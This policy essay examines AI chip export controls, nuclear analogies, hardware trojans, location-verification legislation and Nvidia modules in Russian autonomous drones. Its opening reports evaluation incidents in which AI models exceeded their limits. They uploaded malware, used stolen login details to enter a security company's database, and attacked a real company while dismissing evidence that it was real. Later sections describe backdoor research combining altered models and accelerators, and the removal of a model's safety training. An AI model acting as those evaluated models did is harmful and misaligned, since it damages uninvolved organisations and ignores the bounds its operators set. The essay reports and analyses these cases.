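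In each test, the operators gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it. They told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but treated it as within the scope of the exercise.

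In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were at fault as well as the open connection, because the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers re-ran parts of the test. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

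Other tests have gone wrong in different ways. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

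Nobody at Anthropic decided to attack those organisations, but people did decide to start the models, ask them to carry out a cyberattack on an imaginary target, and run them without the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The premise is therefore true only in the weaker sense that somebody has to decide to run the system, even if nobody intends the harm.

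This weakens the defence of the inertness argument that is based on Hart and Honoré. An operator who does not know that an agent will attack a real company has not made an informed choice to attack it, so there may be no free and informed human act to break the causal chain. The agent's own behaviour might not break it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts treat someone who kills with a spring-gun, a trap that fires by itself, as the direct cause of the death, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. If courts regarded an AI agent as such a mechanism, they would hold at least the operator responsible. Responsibility would be unlikely to extend to the chipmaker, because courts do not normally hold people responsible for kinds of harm they could not foresee.

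The incidents are also a poor argument for restricting chip exports. Each run used one copy of a model working alone for 10 to 34 hours, so a chip shortage would hardly have prevented it. The developer was American, so a ban on sales to China would not have affected the tests. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. For accidents of this kind, those who tell governments to focus on software and operators seem to be right, though one of their premises was too strong.

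### A narrower version

A defender of chip sales can drop the claim that inert things are harmless and argue as follows:

1. A data-centre chip does harm only in combination with a model, electricity and someone who starts the system.
2. Most people who put that combination together use it harmlessly.
3. Wanting AI chips is therefore weak evidence that a buyer is dangerous.
4. A government that blocks a sale should have some further reason, such as what it knows about the buyer, or the number of chips and how hard they would be to replace.

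This version of the argument holds for the student who buys a graphics card, and probably for the British university with its H200. It is much weaker for a hostile state that orders a hundred thousand H200s it cannot get elsewhere. It barely applies to an embedded module that an engineer has already wired into an armed drone, because everything the chip needed is already there.

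## Are AI chips like nuclear weapons, or like uranium?

People sometimes compare AI chips to nuclear weapons and sometimes to enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, after more processing, be used in a bomb. A good argument against one comparison may not apply to the other.

The bomb comparison fails if taken literally, because a nuclear weapon is complete and has one use, while an H200 does nothing on its own and has many uses. But Amodei said "a bit like", and he was presumably thinking about arming an adversary rather than about the properties of a processor. In another version of his remark, the company selling nuclear weapons to North Korea boasts that Boeing made the missile casings. This version mocks the claim that the United States gains when China's AI industry runs on American hardware. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to Huang in an April 2026 interview, Huang called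 the comparison "lunacy".

Huang's point that a billion people own Nvidia GPUs is a good reply to the comparison with nuclear weapons, which people don't own for harmless purposes, but not to the comparison with uranium. Governments guard nuclear fuel even though millions of people use the electricity it produces. Most of the billion GPUs are also not the data-centre AI chips at issue. Sastry and colleagues estimate that those chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

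Patel then compared AI chips to uranium. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and said that China can make AI chips itself. He added that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity. This is a fair challenge, because almost everything a modern state does takes electricity. But the United States cannot withhold electricity from China, which Patel says has plenty of energy and too few chips to use it. The case for restricting chips depends on their scarcity, and therefore on whether Huang is right that China can make its own.

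Patel also asked how Chinese companies could do the same things without Nvidia's chips if they want those chips because they are better. Huang answered that a buyer who can't get anything better takes what is available. That is true, but export controls are meant to leave the buyer with a worse chip.

### Uranium, centrifuges and training runs

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium in an appendix to their paper. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium can fuel a reactor, but a bomb requires much more enrichment. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may or may not reach a dangerous level of capability. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor.

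The analogy between chips and uranium is inexact, as noted in the appendix. Enrichment changes the uranium, whereas training processes data and leaves the chip unchanged. The chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. This only slightly weakens the case for control, because governments restrict centrifuges too. But it means an owner can train one model after another on the same chips.

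Nuclear inspectors pay close attention to enrichment capacity because it determines "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. An inspector could do a similar sum for AI:

time needed = work required ÷ (number of machines × speed of each)

Physics sets a minimum amount of work needed to enrich uranium, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. If a new method needed a tenth of the arithmetic, a twelve-day training run would finish in just over a day on the same chips. Sastry and colleagues expect this to weaken limits based on hardware, although each year's most advanced models have so far taken more compute than their predecessors.

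### The four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Outsiders can detect a large cluster of AI chips by its power use and size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling, and occupies a building that satellites can see. Only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. However, an owner could put a data centre underground, and a satellite image does not show whether the computers inside are training AI or hosting websites. Single chips are much harder to find. Unlike uranium, they emit no radiation that would help border officials notice them or inspectors check that a declared amount is really there.

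AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. The holder can unplug the chip, and computing time taken by one user isn't available to anyone else. Algorithms are harder to keep from others. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory, much as they can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. But uranium's enrichment level also hints at its intended use, while a chip's total processing performance (TPP) does not. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to below 5 per cent, and bomb makers want about 90 per cent.

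In terms of supply, chips look easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that the crucial chip companies are all in the United States or four places friendly to it: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

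### Can the suppliers keep others out?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They argue that enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition and that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers already get them into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, so the concentration of supply is temporary. The skills to make slightly less advanced chips are already spreading, and better algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware.

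Recent developments have strengthened their case. In 2024 Belfield reported that most assessments put a Chinese supply chain years if not decades away. By June 2026, AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) found that Chinese firms were beginning to make near-frontier chips with several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It projected that the firms would print millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) that year, for Huawei to package into AI accelerators. That is less computing power than the number of dies suggests, because Huawei's 910C has only a third to a half of the H200's performance, on Patel's figures.

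AEI, an American think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion to Horowitz and Kahn and wants the United States and its allies to stop China from buying and upgrading the older machines as well. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that controls on hardware alone will keep China from developing advanced AI further.

Smuggling and catch-up by competitors do not by themselves make chips different from uranium. North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal supply networks, yet few people conclude that controls on nuclear materials are pointless. A control can be worth having if it makes a technology slower and more expensive to get. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls delay competitors, but they criticize people who expect the controls to stop the technology from spreading, as the non-proliferation system has largely done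 with bombs. They seem right, because a state without a bomb has no older bomb to use instead, whereas Chinese developers are training models now on whatever chips they have.

### No critical mass

A bomb needs a minimum amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a weapon. A tenth of that isn't enough for a bomb. Once a state has enough, even a crude bomb can change how every rival treats it.

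Horowitz and Kahn point out that AI has no such threshold. Its value rises gradually with performance, as with engines or aircraft carriers. Patel, who favours restrictions, likewise told Huang that there is no key threshold and that any extra compute helps. If both are right, the ten-thousandth chip a state acquires matters about as much as the one before it, whereas the last kilogram of uranium it needs for a bomb matters a great deal.

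This could change if AI systems took over AI research and gave one country a lead that others could never close. Horowitz and Kahn mention the possibility but call superintelligence an unproven concept. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) take it more seriously in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They defend *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It proposes that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project, and that they track high-end chips much as they track fissile material. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with nuclear deterrence "pedagogical" and say the argument rests on features of AI itself, such as supply chains for the best hardware that are fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years.

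### Civilian use and privacy

Most uses of AI chips are peaceful, but so are most uses of uranium fuel. The more serious objection to comparing them is that peaceful and dangerous uses are visibly different in nuclear technology but not in AI. In *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Klyman and Piliero accept that bombs and advanced AI models both depend on finite physical inputs. But a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so other countries can treat either activity as a warning. AI models offer no equivalent warning, because the same system might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

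The line between civilian and military nuclear material is not entirely sharp, since France extracts plutonium, which can also be used in weapons, from spent fuel for its power stations. But inspectors can measure uranium enrichment. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of compute used in training, which is a poor guide to danger. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer operations than even the lower threshold.

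The missing line also makes control more intrusive. Uranium in bulk is useful for little besides electricity and bombs, so inspectors can watch the power station and ignore the households it supplies. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so to learn whether a cluster is being used for harm, an inspector has to find out what its users are computing, which may involve medical records or trade secrets. A worldwide system that did this thoroughly would give whoever ran it a great deal of power, which a government could abuse. This objection is much weaker against a licence requirement for large exports, which doesn't involve inspecting anyone's files. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing for similar reasons.

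In principle, a chip could ease the problem in a way that uranium cannot. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building mechanisms into chips that would let a foreign owner prove compliance with the conditions of sale. These mechanisms would have to distinguish dangerous work from ordinary work without exposing the rest of the owner's activity, and there is no established way to do this.

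### Ageing

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stockpile lasts indefinitely for practical purposes, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years. Belfield counts this in favour of controls, because a company at the frontier must keep buying new generations of chips, which gives suppliers continuing leverage over it. But outdated chips still work, so a company that loses the race to build the best model may still be able to run last year's without difficulty.

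### Copying the product

The comparison is weakest after the material has become a product. Exploding a bomb destroys the uranium in it, and even an unexploded bomb ties its uranium up. A second bomb needs a second batch:

uranium for n bombs = n × uranium for one bomb

A developer trains a model only once. After that, the weights are a file, and the chips that produced it are free for other work:

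chips for n running copies = n × chips to run one copy

The formula does not include the compute used for training, however large. If a model needs 10^24 FLOP to train and three H200s to run, a thousand H200s could train it in twelve days at peak speed and then run 333 copies. Someone with only three H200s would need almost eleven years to train it, even ignoring the extra memory that training requires, but could start running it the same day they got a copy of the weights.

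A model's weights file contains the result of the expensive training step, so sending it to another state is like emailing enriched uranium, whereas a state that receives a leaked bomb design still needs uranium. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to this and consider it a significant limit on their analogy. They also describe how researchers used $200 and one GPU to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. Export controls on data-centre chips could not have prevented that.

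Chips still limit how many copies of a model can run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how an international agreement might stop people from using AI to automate forbidden research. A violator would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model, so the paper proposes guarding both. It concedes that AI companies' security would probably not hold against a well-resourced state.

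Controlling the finished model has its own difficulties. On 12 June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A day later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone may download. The US government later reversed the ban on Fable 5. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) comment that a deployed commercial model "is not enriched uranium", because cutting off customers who depend on it drives them to other suppliers. Their remark is about models rather than chips, which customs officers can physically hold.

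### Which policies the comparison supports

Defenders of the comparison can answer many of these objections by applying it only to the supply chain, where a few firms make a costly physical input and governments can record where it goes. Belfield comes close to this position. His proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Countries that accepted inspection of their most advanced AI projects would get large quantities of the best chips. He says the case would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train them on scattered hardware.

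The objection that AI has many uses does not defeat the narrower claim, because chips can be registered whatever they are used for. But the objection that AI can be copied still applies, and the claim gets weaker as China makes more of its own chips.

| Feature | How well it carries over | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated supply | Well, but less each year | Joint controls by the few supplier countries, including on chipmaking machines |
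| Excludability | Fairly well for large orders | Licences that delay a rival, with a plan for using the time |
| Detectability | Only for large clusters | Reporting and inspection of big data centres |
| Quantifiability | Well for amounts, badly for danger | Chip registers and limits on quantity |
| Minimum quantity | Badly | Gradual limits; a ban on every last chip gains little |
| Civilian use | Badly | Exemptions for consumers and small users |
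| Ageing | Badly, which helps suppliers | Conditions on continuing supply, with regular updates to thresholds |
| Copying | Badly | Protection of weights before anyone releases or steals them |

Even where the comparison holds, it does not obviously favour a ban. The United States does want to send enriched uranium to other countries, on conditions, although Patel told Huang that "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries". Klyman and Piliero note that it pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. A government that followed the uranium comparison would sell chips to buyers whose use it could check and refuse the others, but it would be hard to check how an H200 in a Chinese data centre was being used.

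## Tampered hardware: backdoors, remote shutdown and dependence on a rival's chips

A Chinese company that buys an H200 can measure the chip's speed and memory, but it cannot easily find out whether the chip does anything that the datasheet leaves out. The risk to the buyer is that the maker has built in a hardware backdoor, a hidden function that serves someone other than the owner. Engineers call a malicious circuit added to a chip a hardware trojan.

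### Where tampering can happen

Many companies help make an AI chip. The designer buys ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms and sends the finished design to a factory, often in another country. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) lists who could add a malicious circuit: the designer, the supplier of a block, someone who intercepts the design files, or the manufacturer. One of them acting alone is often enough. A spy could also open a shipment and alter the server around the chip. Firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip, can still be compromised after delivery, because owners install updates from the manufacturer.

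A trojan in an AI chip could corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). It could also make the chip fail. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes an attack in which a factory or supplier alters the multiply-accumulate circuits so that they wear out early. The chip passes the designer's final tests but starts making errors after the customer has it.

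A chip needs some connection to the outside world to leak data or to receive a shutdown command. A laboratory that keeps its cluster off the internet therefore has some protection against both, but none against a chip designed to miscalculate or wear out early.

Testing cannot easily rule any of this out. If a malicious circuit stays dormant until it receives one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try all 2^64 of them (about 1.8 × 10^19). Testers could compare the chip with a clean one, but no clean one exists if the designer did the tampering. The remaining option is to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit and work out what every part of it is for. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice. A government could afford to do it for a few chips, but it still would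 not know for certain whether the thousands it had not opened were clean.

### Two demonstrations

Warnecke and colleagues put a trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on a programmable chip. As the accelerator loaded a model that recognises traffic signs, the trojan replaced 30 of the model's weights, fewer than one in a thousand. The model file itself never changed, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack. The model still classified about 94 per cent of ordinary images correctly, as it did on the untampered accelerator. But when a particular pattern covered a sixteenth of the image, the attack succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and the system read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. The trojan made the circuit 0.24 per cent larger and did not slow it down.

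This attack is hard to carry out. A chipmaker does not usually know which model a customer will run, so the trojan ships without the altered weights. Someone must later obtain the model, choose which weights to change and load the new values into the device. The researchers think governments and multinational companies could do this. They expect the method to work on chips with fixed circuits, such as Google's TPU, but they did not build a version for such chips.

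In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), Amgain, Paria and colleagues extended the idea to language models by splitting the backdoor between an altered model and an altered accelerator. The altered model behaved normally on trusted hardware, and neither half set off the detection tools the researchers tried. When the two ran together, a trigger in the user's request made the model refuse to answer up to 99.5 per cent of the time. In another version, the trigger appeared in the model's own output, so screening requests would not have helped. The researchers checked the accelerator's design files with detection software but did not try physical tests on a finished chip.

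The attacker in this scenario is a supplier that handles both the customer's model and the custom chip that will run it. Nvidia sells the same data-centre chip to many customers, who load their own weights afterwards, so this attack would be much harder for Nvidia. A crude shutdown function, however, would not require any knowledge of the model.

### What is known of real cases

Intelligence agencies have tampered with other equipment. A 2010 National Security Agency (NSA) document leaked by Edward Snowden describes American agents intercepting shipments of network devices, adding surveillance implants and sending the devices on to their buyers. In 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and rigged its products so the agencies could read customers' messages.

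The best-known report of tampered servers, published by Bloomberg Businessweek in 2018, is disputed. It said that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

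There is no confirmed public case of a backdoor inside an AI chip, but this is limited reassurance because a good backdoor would be hard to find. In the nearest case involving AI hardware, US authorities trying to catch smugglers allegedly hid tracking devices in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Some of the trackers were in the packaging, and the processors were not touched.

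### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for export. According to TRT World, the regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature".

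Neither ground shows that the H20 contained a hidden function. The regulator may have been thinking of Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, an article earlier that year about Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist. Foster said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. He also proposed to prevent future chips from starting up if they were unlicensed, which a Chinese official could reasonably find alarming.

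Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A week later it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. It argued that a secret control is a weakness whoever installs it, because hackers may find it too. It gave the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip, and it made customers distrust the systems that used it.

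The argument about hackers is good, but Nvidia's denial is weak evidence on its own. The company would have said the same thing if it had been hiding something, and it could have been sincere but mistaken if a supplier or factory had altered the chip without its knowledge.

The timing suggests that security was not the only motive. China summoned Nvidia about two weeks after Washington lifted a block on H20 sales, as CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, but the Chinese government later told companies not to buy the chip. In January 2026 it cleared three of the country's largest technology companies to buy the much faster H200, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner.

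Beijing is unlikely to have approved that purchase if it was convinced that Nvidia could switch off its chips. It may have considered the risk acceptable for commercial companies but not for the armed forces, which Huang says would avoid American chips anyway. Or Khawam may be right that Beijing mainly wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Either explanation fits the public evidence better than the idea that Beijing had found a backdoor.

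### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The lawmakers' idea that Beijing objected to was a response to smuggling. A chip would exchange signals with a secure server, and the delay would indicate roughly where the chip was. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It is probably within 500, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Each chip must prove its identity with a secret key, because otherwise another device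 near the server could answer for it. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because the network may be congested, and a chip that is offline sends no reply.

Nvidia has built such software, an optional update that uses the time delay and the chip's security features to indicate which country the chip is in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. In December 2026 the company said it would require non-American "neocloud" providers, which rent out AI computing, to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). After the Russian missile find, Nvidia had said it cannot track products once it has sold them, so that statement is no longer true of some of its data-centre chips.

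The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 and offered a revised text for the annual defence bill in June 2026. The revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips sent abroad. Commerce could accept periodic inspections, or a reliable company's attestation that it still has all its chips, instead of a location signal. The requirement excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not help to trace an embedded module like the one in the missile.

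The Chip Security Act does not ban kill switches, although its supporters say it does. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but that clause does not prohibit such mechanisms. (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Huizenga's version provides only that the section does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. The clause could reassure a Chinese buyer somewhat, but less than a ban would.

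Critics object to the location check itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required capability would give attackers a new way into systems that use American chips, including those of US allies. Huizenga's text partly acknowledges this risk by requiring Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms introduced later would create new vulnerabilities. Still, software that answers a timing signal is much less dangerous than a circuit that can turn the chip off. Nvidia's blog post defends optional monitoring software that customers control, so Nvidia objects mostly to secrecy and compulsion.

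Even if the check worked perfectly, Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, including chips that China had bought legally. From Beijing's perspective, a rival would then have a partial map of its AI data centres.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, says in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise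 inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 now includes its language, along with that of the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The defence bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

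### Harm without tampering

A seller can hurt a buyer that depends on it by cutting off sales, even without a kill switch. Washington stopped H20 sales in 2025 and then allowed them again. The 2027 defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they cannot buy. Beijing has denounced these measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

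An embargo works more slowly than a shutdown. If a country had 100,000 imported AI chips, a working kill switch could disable them all in a day. If the seller instead stopped deliveries and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, the country would still have about 59,000 after five years. But those chips would be well behind the newest ones, and the owner might also have lost software updates and repairs. China is vulnerable to an embargo because its developers still train most of their models on American designs. Beijing therefore had a sensible security reason to turn companies away from the H20 even if the chip had not been tampered with, since every order that went to Huawei instead would reduce the damage from the next American ban.

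The United States depends on factories abroad. It fully manufactures about 10 per cent of its chips at home, according to a proclamation President Trump issued on 14 January 2026. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten to impair national security. The department reached that finding on semiconductors in December 2025, and Trump's proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, including the H200. It exempted chips for American data centres, so the tariff does little to make American AI companies less dependent on Taiwan.

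The US government has formally found that chip imports threaten national security because the country depends on them. The concern is that a war or blockade could stop future shipments, not that an H200 made in Taiwan is a danger once it is running in Texas. China could cause such a disruption even if Taiwan is friendly to the US.

### How far this breaks the inertness argument

Tampered chips remain an exception to the inertness argument. Such a chip still needs electricity and a working system around it, but the victim supplies both without knowing about the tampering. The attacker may have made the important decision years earlier, at a design office or a factory. On the closeness test, a chip with a finished shutdown function scores about as high as the loaded rifle, because it needs at most a signal to trigger it. A trojan like that of Warnecke and colleagues scores lower, because an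 attacker must obtain the model and program the trojan before it does anything.

The exception covers only chips that somebody has tampered with, and no one has publicly shown that any AI chip on the market has been. It does not cover dependence, where the harm comes from chips not being delivered. It also does not help the case for restricting American exports. If Nvidia's chips did contain a secret off switch, each one sold to China would give Washington more leverage, so China would have a reason to block the sale and the United States would not.

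## Chips built into weapons

Even an AI chip that nobody has tampered with can help kill someone if it is built into a weapon. The best-documented case is a small Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

The drone was a Molniya, a winged aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone dived towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

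According to Ukrainian officers and drone specialists, the Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and loaded software trained to recognise certain kinds of object. Nobody steered it after launch. An onboard computer kept it on course by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Near the station it selected a target, most likely the propane tanks. It then failed to get round a building, so it was probably not aiming at the people who died.

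The computer was a Jetson Orin, one of Nvidia's embedded modules. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city, and found cameras and Jetson modules but no antennas through which a pilot could have steered the drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian exile outlet's summary of the article, adds that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The data on the module was not encrypted, so investigators could look at the terrain pictures and read the code that showed which objects the software had been trained to attack.

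This is good evidence that Russia was flying attack drones without pilots. The evidence linking such drones to the three deaths is a little weaker. The *Times* reporters photographed modules in two drones that had not exploded, and Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), from a Norwegian technology site, also says that the readable data came from drones that failed to explode. Everything known about the software comes from the Ukrainian side, which is at war with Russia and wants tighter sanctions.

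Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin. The company described the module as a consumer product that students, developers and startups buy for many useful purposes. It said it does not sell the module in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the *Times* that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Autonomous drones may have killed people before then. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. For more than a year before the Zaporizhzhia attack, Russia had also reportedly been using drones that needed no approval to strike, so there may have been earlier deaths that nobody traced to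 a computer.

### From the Lancet-3 to the S-71M

Investigators had been finding Jetson modules in Russian weapons since 2023.

| Weapon | Found | Module | Reported job of the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 drone | 2023 | Jetson TX2 | Recognises and tracks targets, with an operator on the ground |
| V2U drone | 2025 | Jetson Orin | Searches for and selects targets |
| Shahed MS001 drone | 2025 | Jetson Orin Nano | Finds targets with a heat-sensing camera |
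| Molniya drone | 2026 | Jetson Orin | Navigates by terrain and selects the final target |
| S-71M cruise missile | 2026 | Jetson Orin NX | Not established |

Two soldiers launch a Lancet-3 from a catapult and guide it by radio. Faragasso writes in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* that the Jetson gives the drone targeting abilities it would otherwise lack. Those abilities were unreliable at first. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

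Ukrainian military intelligence said that the key feature of the V2U, a Russian drone, was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). But the drone also has a two-way mobile data link, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, so an operator could probably still intervene. The Institute for the Study of War describes a similar Russian drone, perhaps the same model, that flew in groups of two to six in May 2025 and reportedly struck without an operator's approval.

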